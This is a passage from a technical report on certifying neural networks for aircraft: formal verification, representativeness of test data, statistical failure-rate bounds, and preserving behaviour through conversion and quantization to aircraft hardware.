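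The generator also supplies the missing correct answers. Its inputs include the airplane's true position, so a verifier can compare that position with the network's estimate for every image the generator can produce. Local robustness allows this comparison only for the original images.

The proof then depends on how well the generator represents the camera. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that Katz and colleagues made the analysis feasible partly by using a smaller generator that imitated a better one. They also restricted the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced unnatural images near the original limits of −1 and 1.

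Katz and colleagues measured what the generator missed by finding the closest generated image to each training picture. The generator they chose came close to most of the pictures. Another had collapsed to a narrow range of images and drew only the gaps between the centerline dashes. The collapsed generator would probably make verification easier because its images vary less, and the proof would look just as convincing. The distance check exposes this flaw, but only relative to the training pictures, so it does not show whether the generator can draw a wet runway or one at night. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

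**Closed-loop analysis** considers the airplane's path instead of single estimates. In the taxiing study, a simple formula turns the network's estimates of position p and heading error θ into a steering angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ. The team divided the possible positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384, cells and then followed four steps:

1. For each cell, a verifier found bounds on the steering angle over every state in the cell and every image the generator could draw for it.
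2. Equations of motion gave all the cells that the airplane could reach in the next time step, with some margin for approximation.
3. The team marked every cell beyond the runway's edges, 10 meters to either side of the centerline, as unsafe.
4. It worked backward to mark every cell from which the airplane might reach an unsafe one.

The remaining cells are safe and include nearly every starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive where the airplane is near an edge and pointing outward. Another calculation worked forward from all positions on the runway with heading errors below 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the airplane always reached a region near the centerline and stayed there.

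These conclusions are much closer to the aircraft-level hazard than a robustness proof is. They allow for isolated wrong estimates that later steering corrects, and they would expose small errors that add up over time. But they are still subject to the generator's limits, and they also depend on assumptions about how the airplane moves. The equations leave out wind and skidding and fix the speed at 5 meters per second, a taxiing pace. The GE system is supposed to work just after touchdown, when an airplane is much faster, so this proof would not apply to it.

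The study also did not prove a numerical limit on the airplane's distance from the centerline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing set a limit of 1.5 meters for TaxiNet, a network that performs the same task.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a network this small. In VNN-COMP 2026, nine verifiers resolved all 60 checks on the taxiing network joined to its generator. The harder problem is to justify the claim that the generated images represent what a camera would see.

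### Which premises a proof can support

In the generic argument, a proof most directly supports B3 and B4, the premises that the component meets its requirements, but only for requirements expressed as X and Y. Writing a requirement this way also helps with A2, the premise that the requirements can be verified, because engineers must choose numerical limits.

Formal verification can prove only part of B5, the premise that the finished component handles off-nominal inputs. If the input filter checks each reading against a range, a verifier can prove that no reading outside the range reaches the network, but proving that the filter blocks every strange image requires a definition of "strange".

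A closed-loop proof could support C2, under which requirements mitigate every identified failure condition. For example, it could show that the steering keeps the airplane on the runway as long as the position estimate is off by no more than 3 meters. The applicant would need separate evidence that the error stays within that limit.

Proof also changes the role of B2, the premise that the qualification data represent the operating conditions. The result holds for every input in X, so the applicant no longer has to argue from a sample. But the applicant must argue that X covers the operating conditions, which for images is about as difficult as defending B2.

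No verifier can establish A1, that the requirements capture what the stakeholders need, or C1, that the assessors have found every failure condition. Both premises are about whether a document matches the world, which a verifier cannot check because its inputs do not include the world. A proof also does not establish that the training data were free of malicious examples. It covers the network's behavior inside X regardless of the training data, but an attacker's painted mark may appear only in images outside X.

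### Trusting the verifier

A verifier is software and can be wrong. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed program did so 94 times, and the winner did so once. These are research programs competing on difficult problems, but an applicant would probably start with one of them.

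A false proof is a more serious error than a false counterexample because it is harder to detect. Anyone can detect a false counterexample by running the network on it, except in borderline cases that depend on rounding. The organizers can identify a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample or they already know the answer.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it finished tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200 proofs. But the benchmark team had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and warned that the remaining cases might not reveal unsound verifiers. The scores therefore don't show whether ACT uses a better method or has a bug.

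The aviation standard DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for an applicant to use its output without checking it by other means. The applicant defines what the tool must do in the project and tests whether it does so. The required rigor depends on the software's level and the harm a faulty tool could cause. A verifier can miss an error in the aircraft's software but cannot insert one, so it normally falls into the least demanding of the five qualification levels. For level A or B software, the requirements increase by one level if the applicant uses the proofs to justify omitting other verification work.

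DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must write the properties in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify the claim that the method is sound, and state and justify every assumption in the analysis. The taxiing team's generator and equations of motion would be among these assumptions. An applicant who uses the overarching properties could adopt both standards as a source of evidence about the verifier.

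Qualification tests need problems with known answers, such as the networks built from 3-SAT problems or a VNN-COMP benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made its one error on that benchmark. But passing such tests does not show that a verifier's answer for a new network is correct.

A verifier can give more direct assurance by outputting a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a second, simpler program can check. For the two-neuron example, the certificate could list the pieces [−1, 0] and [0, 1] with the bound y ≤ 1 for each. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover X and that each bound is correct, without needing the verifier's reason for splitting at zero. The applicant would then have to trust only the checker, however complex the verifier was. The checker can be small enough to develop and qualify by conventional methods.

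Proof certificates matter more as verifiers become harder to review. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026 with no recorded errors, was developed in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. If a verifier produced a certificate for each proof, an applicant would not need to know how the verifier was written. VNN-COMP does not yet require these certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

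A certificate applies only to the network and the sets that the user gave to the verifier. The software on the aircraft may round numbers differently, so it requires separate evidence. The checker also does not test whether X and Y were the right sets. If the taxiing team had used the collapsed generator, its proof would have omitted the images with a visible centerline dash, even if every step was correct.

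## Operating conditions, test data and failure rates

A proof covers only inputs that engineers can define, so much of the evidence for a camera network must come from tests. Those tests support Correctness only if the qualification data adequately represent the foreseeable operating conditions (premise B2). To judge that premise, people need a written description of those conditions, a way to compare the data with it, and a rule for what they may conclude from a passed test.

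### Writing down the operating conditions

Engineers describe operating conditions with parameters, such as the angle of the sun, the amount of rain and the airplane's distance from the centerline. They give each parameter a range and record which combinations can occur and, ideally, how often. EASA calls the conditions in which a network is meant to work the network's operational design domain. Foreseeable operating conditions are broader because they also include known abnormal conditions, such as a dirty lens. The network component has to handle these too, though its input filter may do so by blocking the image.

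*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* makes a hierarchy of people responsible for specifying, auditing and agreeing on the operating conditions. The hierarchy includes the customer, safety engineers, system engineers, AI engineers and the regulator, who need different levels of detail. A customer might ask for landings on any paved runway in daylight, which a system engineer would turn into sun angles and an AI engineer into requirements on images. The error tolerances also depend on these details, so a gap in the description can affect the requirements as well as the data.

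The description of operating conditions can be short if a network has only a few numerical inputs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives one for each of two research systems that help an aircraft avoid another, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. For the system that uses turns, the other aircraft can be up to 56,000 feet away, in any direction and on any relative heading, with up to 55 seconds until the two are closest.

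Some entries are single values. In the horizontal system, the aircraft that receives the advice always flies at 865 feet per second, and in the vertical system, the other aircraft never climbs or descends. The team chose these values because its earlier simulations used them. This is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but an applicant could not do the same. Other aircraft climbing is a foreseeable condition that Correctness covers, and evidence from this domain would leave it out.

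Five parameters with ten bins each have 100,000 combinations. Testers can instead cover every pair of bins from different parameters, an approach EASA anticipates in its guidance. Five parameters form ten pairs, each with 100 combinations of bins, so there are only 1,000 to cover, and a single test case covers ten of them. But this can miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet runway and worn paint.

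### Comparing the data with the conditions

A data set can include samples from every part of the domain but in the wrong proportions. To check for this, Stefani and colleagues first choose a target distribution for each parameter. In order of preference, they take it from real operations, reference simulations, a physical argument, or expert judgment or existing standards. They flag any parameter that has none of these. In their demonstration, all the targets came from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. For example, they assumed that the time to closest approach is uniformly distributed because it counts down steadily during an encounter.

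The team then divided each range into bins, usually 100, and compared each bin's target share pᵢ with its observed share qᵢ. It used two measures, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D and a form of Cramér's V:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

V = √( Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ )

D and V are both zero when the images match the operating conditions perfectly. If half of all landings are at night but only 10% of the images are, D is 0.51 and V is 0.8. The team rates D as excellent below 0.05 and as a failure at 0.5 or above. For V, the limits are 0.1 and 0.4. The team set these values as guidance because EASA prescribes none.

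EASA's guidance names the chi-squared test, which checks whether chance alone could explain the differences. The team tried it and found it unsuitable for large data sets. If 50.2% of a million images show night instead of the intended 50%, the test firmly rejects the data, although the difference hardly matters. With the same shares in a thousand images, it does not reject the data. The team had 1.97 million rows of simulation data, and the test rejected even a parameter whose distribution was almost perfectly flat. The rows also came from successive moments of the same simulated flights, so they lacked the independence the test requires, which may have contributed to the rejection.

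| System | Parameter | Target | Bins with data | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Relative altitude | Normal | 89.7% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Vertical | Own climb or descent rate | Normal | 64.4% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Vertical | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Horizontal | Distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal | Bearing | Uniform | 99.4% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
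| Horizontal | Relative heading | Uniform | 95.3% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| Horizontal | Other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Horizontal | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Four of the eight parameters fail on D. The team did not set out to collect representative data, so the failures show only that the method can detect a mismatch. Relative altitude is the clearest example. Almost 90% of its bins contain data, but most samples lie within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target distribution is much wider.

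The published values of V seem too low. By the formula, a V of 0.17 for relative altitude would mean that moving at most 8.5% of the samples to other bins would produce a perfect match. This is incompatible with a D of 1.04 and with the concentration around zero. The values would make sense if the team had also divided by √99, where 99 is the number of bins minus one. The correct V would then be about 1.7, a clear failure. The team presents V as a cross-check on D, so an applicant who relied on these values could wrongly conclude that the altitude data were good.

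A failing score doesn't show whether the data or the target is wrong. For instance, real encounters may not come equally from every direction, and data that matched the uniform target for bearing would then be unrepresentative. The method also checks one parameter at a time. Half of a set of runway images could show night and half could show rain, as intended, with none showing a rainy night. A separate check of pairs would find that gap, but not a combination that was present in the wrong proportion.

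Images are harder still because the parameters describe the scene, not the pixels. Two pictures with the same sun angle and rainfall can have different tire marks, and nobody will check the distribution of tire marks unless they are listed as a parameter.

### Why qualification data stay separate

Development and qualification data must both reflect the operating conditions, so they will be statistically similar. Under the GE argument, however, the two activities must not share data. Developers who know the qualification data may produce a network that performs well only on those data. Exposure to the development data may also bias the qualification activity toward passing or failing the network. The 2026 report notes that the first problem would not arise if the qualification data fully captured the operating conditions, which is impossible when conditions vary continuously.

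The bias can arise without any intent to cheat. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each give a wrong answer for 10% of images in the long run, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The team tests all of them on the same 1,000 images and picks the best. By chance, the winner will typically have an error rate of about 8.2% on those images, although it is no better than the others. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn that testing several models on one test set can invalidate guarantees about new data unless the team controls the process carefully. They also include an independent check that the developers used the data correctly throughout.

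Training and test sets can contain nearly identical images even when they are stored in separate files. This happens when a team randomly splits the frames of one video between the two sets, because neighboring frames look almost the same. Putting each flight entirely in one set avoids this, and putting each airport entirely in one set also tests whether the network can handle runways that were not in its training data.

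### What a test without failures shows

If a network fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time. With no failures on all 26,396 runway test images, the bound would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 8,800 images. A bound of 10⁻⁹ would require about three billion tests without a failure, which would take 95 years at one image per second. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

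The calculation depends on three conditions. The first is a tolerance that defines failure. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) describe several measures whose limits the designer sets. One is the largest error on any test input, and its limit makes each image a pass or a fail. Another is the bias, which is the average signed error. A network that is 5 meters too far left on half the images and 5 meters too far right on the rest has zero bias, so a low bias does not show how often the network fails. The runway requirements set no tolerance, so nobody can say how many of the 26,396 images the network got wrong.

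The tests must also be independent, and successive video frames are not. Neighboring runway pictures are only a second apart, so they show the same light, shadows and stretch of asphalt. If the test images came from runs of 60 frames and the network always succeeded or failed on a whole run, there would be only 440 independent tests, and the bound would rise to about 0.7%. The images also all come from one runway, so they count as only one sample of how the network performs across different runways.

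Finally, inputs in service must follow the same distribution as the test data. Because a frozen network is deterministic, its failure rate is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes this as:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here, 1(x) is 1 if the network gives a wrong answer for input x and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs. The failure rate therefore depends on both the network and the conditions it operates in. If an airline moves its aircraft to snowier airports, the rate can change even though the network's weights stay the same.

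If a test set matches the real proportions, rare conditions get few tests. If snow occurs in 1% of landings, a representative set of 26,396 images contains about 264 with snow, and passing all of them shows only that the failure rate in snow is below about 1.1%. Testers can instead collect extra snow images and weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as Levy and Perl propose for the conditions that might disturb a car's braking system. The weights must come from a trustworthy record of the operating conditions.

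### From images to flight hours

Tests give a failure rate per image, but the safety assessment sets targets per flight hour. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how wrong answers combine to make the system fail. Pai, a researcher at NASA Ames, does this for a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a no-entry sign. A malfunction of the warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai allows for other causes of malfunction, the number of signs and the length of a flight, and concludes that the sign detector may fail with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

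The detector looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of failure is:

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The detector reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124. A network that misses one image in ten would therefore be good enough, and testers could demonstrate that with thousands of images instead of billions.

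The benefit depends on the misses being independent, an assumption Pai defends. But the airplane's speed, the pilot's reaction time and the braking distance leave little more than a second for all 12 images, so glare that hides the sign in one image will probably affect the others. Suppose one sign in a hundred is in glare that makes the network miss it in 90% of images. The detector will fail on nearly all of these signs, or about 1% of all signs, which is 50 times the limit, even if the network's average miss rate is still 10%. An applicant would need to measure how often the detector fails over a whole encounter, because this can't be calculated from the average miss rate per image.

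A catastrophic condition requires far more testing. Suppose a runway alignment system is used once per flight and flights last four hours. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour then allows a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. Testers would need 750 million independent landings without a failure to support that figure. Redundancy could reduce the burden. Three channels that each failed once in a thousand landings would all fail together only once in a billion, but only if their failures were independent. Failures of cameras on the same airplane may not be independent, because the cameras view the same runway in the same light.

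### Methods that claim more from less data

Several statistical methods promise stronger conclusions or need fewer tests, but each adds assumptions. Pai chooses the size of the test set with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here, ε is the permitted difference and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. The formula holds only for a network fixed before anyone used the data, so it does not apply to the training set, although Pai suggests that the procedure can size both training and test sets.

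Hoeffding's inequality suits moderate failure rates but is extremely inefficient for rare failures, because the required number of samples, n, grows with 1/ε². Levy and Perl propose using it to calculate how many samples would certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, but they do not give the number, which is more than 2 × 10¹⁸. Testing that many images at a billion per second would take about 70 years. The simpler calculation for a test without failures requires only 4.6 billion images.

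Generalization bounds are meant to give an upper limit on a network's error on new inputs, based on its error on the training data. They must allow for training having picked the network from a huge number of possible ones. In the simplest version, the allowance depends on how many networks the parameters could represent. The runway network has 2,290 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number and the 179,327 training images are independent, the bound guarantees only that the failure rate on new images is at most about 38 percentage points higher than on the training images. A separate test set of 26,396 independent images would reduce the margin to less than one percentage point.

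More refined bounds exist, but *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) describes the available ones as very pessimistic compared with observed performance. It adds that developers commonly train networks on far fewer examples than the theory requires. A loose bound gives an applicant almost no evidence to use in an argument, even if the network is good.

**Statistical robustness certificates** estimate how often small random disturbances change a network's answer. The RoMA method, which Levy and Perl recommend, disturbs one image many times and each time records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many images.

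The curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates far lower than its sample could show directly. Suppose 1,000 disturbed images give wrong-answer scores with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, so the normal curve puts the failure rate at about 10⁻⁹. But if one disturbance in 10,000 triggers an entirely different response, the sample has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The scores would still appear to fit a normal curve, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They report that RoMA agrees with exact calculations to within 1%, which is useful for common failures but cannot validate an estimate of one in a billion.

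Levy and Perl's certificate does not cover mistakes on undisturbed images, because gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. They also compare a failure rate per disturbed image with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, without converting between the two. They illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system but report no measured failure rate for it.

In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to individual outputs while the network is in use. Their tool perturbs the current input many times and accepts the network's output if enough of the perturbed copies produce the same output. They tune the threshold to separate normal images from images altered by known attacks. As with local robustness proofs, a stable output can still be wrong.

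**Importance sampling** concentrates tests where failures are likely, then corrects for how rarely those conditions occur. Suppose a dangerous set of conditions has a probability of one in a million, and the network fails half of the tests there. A hundred simulated cases from that set are enough to estimate that it contributes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate. Random testing would need about a million cases to enter the set once.

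*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a runway detector fails to detect the runway in a simulator. In its model of normal operations, approach angles average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under this model, about three approaches in 100,000 are steeper than 5 degrees. If the standard deviation were 0.6, there would be about 14 times as many, and any failures on these steep approaches would contribute about 14 times as much to the estimate. According to the paper, flight records could improve the model. Engineers would still have to show that the simulator resembles the real world and that the search has not missed another set of conditions in which the network fails.

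### Two questions the GE team left open

The 2026 report lists how to test representativeness efficiently in complex operating conditions as an open question. Stefani and colleagues' method is a partial answer for systems with a few numerical inputs, if someone can justify the target distributions. For camera images, no comparable list of parameters is known to be complete, so premise B2 would still depend largely on judgment.

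The GE team also asks how to quantify a network's failure probability, as engineers do for traditional sensors, so that they can write requirements to mitigate the failures. Pai offers a definition and a way to derive a limit. The comparison with sensors is weak, however, because every copy of a network has the same errors, as with other software. If a thousand aircraft landed toward the same low sun, their landings would not be independent tests.

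## From the trained model to the aircraft computer

Developers usually train and test a network on powerful computers with graphics processors. An aircraft needs a different program that runs on hardware suitable for certification and always finishes on time. Converting the trained network into that program takes several steps, and each can change the outputs. A proof or test result for the trained network therefore does not automatically hold for the code on the aircraft, which must itself have Correctness.

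### How each step can change the outputs

The developers first export the network to a format that other programs can read, commonly ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which records the network's operations, the connections between them and the weights. Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research center ONERA, note that ONNX does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number type. For example, an 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. If a neuron adds 1 to 127, some hardware wraps around to −128, which ReLU then replaces with 0. Other hardware stops at 127. One program could therefore output 0 and another 127 from the same ONNX file.

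Next, a converter translates the file for the aircraft's software and removes parts needed only for training, such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. If dropout stayed active in flight, the network could give different answers to the same image. Cima and colleagues also warn that the training and aircraft environments may implement the same operation differently, interpret its settings differently or encode the input differently. Engineers can convert the result back and compare it with the original, but this checks only the network's structure, not how the aircraft computer will execute it.

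Developers may also shrink the network to fit the aircraft computer. Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little, and is usually followed by further training. In one experiment described by Cima and colleagues, pruning removed about 30% of the calculations in an image classifier, and its error rate fell slightly, from 6.75% to 6.60%. On 10,000 test images, that is 15 fewer errors. But the pruned network could, for example, have corrected 115 of the original's errors and introduced 100 new ones, so an applicant could not assume that it was still right on every image the original classified correctly.

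Quantization replaces the network's numbers with integers of fewer bits. If the original numbers lie between α and β and the integers have n bits, the usual step size is:

s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

For weights between −1 and 1 and 8-bit integers, s is about 0.0078. A weight of 0.3 becomes the integer 38, which represents 0.298. Each weight can be off by up to s/2, or 0.0039. If a neuron in the runway network receives all 128 pixels and their average value is 0.5, these errors could shift its sum by as much as 128 × 0.5 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.25. The errors normally cancel to a large extent, but this is not guaranteed.

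To quantize a network, engineers must also choose a range for its intermediate values, often by running sample data through it. If the samples include no snow and a snowy runway produces values above that range, the software may cut them off at the upper limit, which can cause errors in conditions missing from the samples.

A compiler then translates the program into instructions for the target processor, and it may reorder or combine calculations to save time. In exact arithmetic, the order of a sum makes no difference. But a 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven significant digits, so a computer gets:

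(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format cannot represent −99,999,999, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. Few sums in a network combine numbers of such different sizes, and the differences are usually tiny.

Finally, the result depends on the processor that executes the instructions. Some processors can multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Some keep extra digits during a calculation and drop them when they store the result in memory. A graphics processor runs thousands of units in parallel, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. So even a frozen network may give slightly different answers to the same input.

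### What has to stay the same

Semantics preservation means the program on the aircraft keeps the behavior that the developers verified in the trained network. Cima and colleagues list conditions for this in decreasing order of strength: the program and the network give identical outputs for every input, their outputs are within a small distance ε of each other for every input, or their outputs are close only on average.

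If the implementation's outputs are identical to the trained network's, everything shown about the trained network also holds for the implementation. If they always lie within ε of the trained network's, the largest error can grow by at most ε. A local robustness limit of δ becomes δ + 2ε, because the outputs for the original and the disturbed image can each shift by up to ε in opposite directions. If the outputs are close only on average, no limit on individual outputs is preserved, since a few inputs could still give very different answers.

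Exact replication is demanding because engineers have to reproduce every choice that affects rounding. Valot and colleagues divide these choices into four levels, each of which adds detail to the one before:

0. The mathematical formulas.
1. The number types, and what happens when a result does not fit.
2. The order of every operation, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials.
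3. The assignment of operations to the processor's hardware, and the rounding rule.

Only the last level ensures identical outputs. Engineers could reach it by reconstructing everything the training software does, but that software is very large and changes regularly. TensorFlow, a widely used training framework, had more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021, according to Cima and colleagues.

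Valot and colleagues therefore propose approximate replication with an explicit error budget. Suppose a position estimate must be within 3 meters of the true position, and the trained network's largest error on the test data is 2.4 meters. The implementation may then differ from the trained network by up to 0.6 meters on any test input without exceeding the limit. Engineers repeat this calculation for every measure the developers used, such as the average error, and use the smallest allowance.

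This divides the work in two. The developers compare the trained network's outputs with the correct answers and leave enough margin to cover the budget. The implementation team then compares the two versions' outputs, without needing the correct answers or the original measures.

### Two helicopter networks

The team tried the method on two networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 measurements at each of 16 moments, and the other computes the loads on the aircraft. The test sets had 4,288 and 2,000 samples.

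The code generators did not support every operation in the ONNX files, so the team had to adapt the files manually. None of the generators the team considered could handle the main operation in the weight estimator, so the engineers rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. A manual step like this can introduce mistakes unrelated to rounding.

The strictest limit came from R², which measures how much of the variation in the correct answers the network accounts for. The limit was a difference of 0.008 for the weight estimator and 0.015 for the loads network. The table gives the largest difference between each version and the trained network, with the team's verdict.

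| Version | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Loads network (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point, server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| bfloat16 (a shortened 32-bit format), server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
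| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The engineers ran only the 32-bit versions on the embedded processor, with compiler optimization turned off. The results are good evidence for a cautious 32-bit implementation of a small network, but they do not show how a quantized version would behave on the aircraft's hardware. Two of the verdicts for the loads network are puzzling, because the reported difference of 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015. They would make sense if the team had rounded its figures down.

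The limits themselves seem too generous. R² depends on the mean squared error. If the trained network's error on a sample is e and the implementation shifts the output by d, the new mean squared error is:

mean(e²) + 2 · mean(e·d) + mean(d²)

The published formula limits the middle term to 2ε times the size of the bias, the average signed error. This limit holds if every output shifts by the same amount, but it can fail if the shifts differ. Suppose the trained network's errors on two samples are +1 and −1, so the bias is zero, and the implementation pushes each error 0.1 further from zero. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, above the formula's limit of 1.01.

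A safe limit has to use the mean absolute error instead, which is 0.053 for the weight estimator and 0.033 for the loads network. With the published figures, this lowers the allowance for both networks to about 0.003. The 32-bit versions still pass easily because their differences are thousands of times smaller. The 16-bit floating-point weight estimator has a difference of about 0.003, which is too close to the allowance to tell whether it passes.

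The team measured the differences only on the test inputs, so even a corrected limit would not cover other inputs. Valot and colleagues suggest that later work could prove a limit for all inputs or bound the probability of exceeding it.

### When a proof meets rounding

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the code on the aircraft rounds after almost every operation. Suppose a verifier proves that an output never exceeds 1, and the exact output for one input is 1. If the code rounds upward there and returns 1.0000001, the bound fails for the code, though an excess that small would hardly matter for a steering angle.

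Rounding could matter where software turns numbers into a choice, as when ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose a proof shows that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is close ahead, but in one such encounter its score is only 0.00000001 higher than that of "turn left". Rounding could reverse the order, and ACAS Xu would then issue "clear of conflict" with another aircraft close ahead.

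Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving a stricter limit than the code has to meet. To show that the code's position error stays within 3 meters, they could prove a limit of 2.99 meters in exact arithmetic. They would then prove that the code differs from the exact function by at most 0.01 meters across the input set. Measuring the difference on test inputs would not be enough, because the original proof covers every input.

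Numerical analysis supplies limits of this kind. When a computer adds n products of weights and inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about:

n · 2⁻²⁴ · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

For a neuron with 128 inputs whose products have absolute values that add up to 10, the limit is about 0.00008. It holds for any order of addition, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format. Engineers must then trace the error through the later layers, which may amplify it. This is manageable for a network as small as the runway example, though the final limit may be much larger than any error that occurs in practice.

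A verifier could instead analyze the rounded operations. That removes the need for a margin, but it makes the problem harder and ties the proof to one order of operations on one kind of hardware. In a quantized network, integer addition gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows, so a proof about the integer network can match the code exactly. However, the proof must cover the quantized network, not the original.

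### Checking twice

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* limits the examination of a network to two checks against the qualification data, rather than one after every stage from design to deployment. Engineers run the first check on the finished model, after training, pruning and optimization, and the second on the version deployed on the target platform or a suitable proxy.

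The GE team believes this is enough because its premises for the three properties together provide "logical safeguards", so that the two checks will reveal any shortcomings. It gives no experiment to support this belief.

It is reasonable to skip the stages in between because the second check tests the combined result of conversion, quantization, compilation and execution. Engineers don't need to know which step caused an error, as long as the error appears in the test results. If the converter had left dropout on or misread the pixel scale, the implementation would almost certainly fail this check. Cima and colleagues likewise conclude that engineers can establish a network's performance directly on the aircraft's hardware, although they still want an analysis of any differences from the trained model.

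But both checks use the same data, so they can miss the same faults. Suppose a conversion fault affects one image in 100,000. A set of 26,396 independent images has a 77% chance of containing none of the affected images, and running the set twice does not lower that chance. The other premises do not rule out such a fault by themselves. Most concern the requirements, the data or the training. C1 would cover the fault only if the safety assessors had thought of it, and the two network failure conditions that the GE team lists do not include conversion faults. If all three channels ran the same faulty code, they might agree on the wrong answer, in which case the flight management system would not announce a failure.

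The trained network and its implementation can also both pass a test even though their outputs differ widely. If the error limit is 2 meters, the trained network's output for an image could be 1.9 meters too far left and the implementation's 1.9 meters too far right. Both would pass, but the 3.8-meter difference suggests a serious conversion fault, which might make the implementation exceed the limit on other images.

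Comparing the outputs directly, as in the helicopter study, would expose this. Engineers wouldn't need to know the correct answers, so they could go far beyond the qualification data, using unlabeled images and inputs designed to cause overflow. The main obstacle is speed. Cima and colleagues note that aircraft hardware is not designed to process large data sets.

A fast proxy could help, but the GE team does not define what makes one "suitable". In the helicopter study, the largest difference for the 32-bit loads network was 0.0000003 on the server and 0.0000007 on the embedded processor. The server was close enough for that purpose, but it did not reproduce the embedded processor's rounding. An applicant who used a proxy would need evidence that it matched the real hardware within the error budget. A later change of processor could undermine that evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report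 that EASA expects an impact analysis after any such change to decide which assurance work the applicant must repeat.

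## Finding and containing harmful outputs

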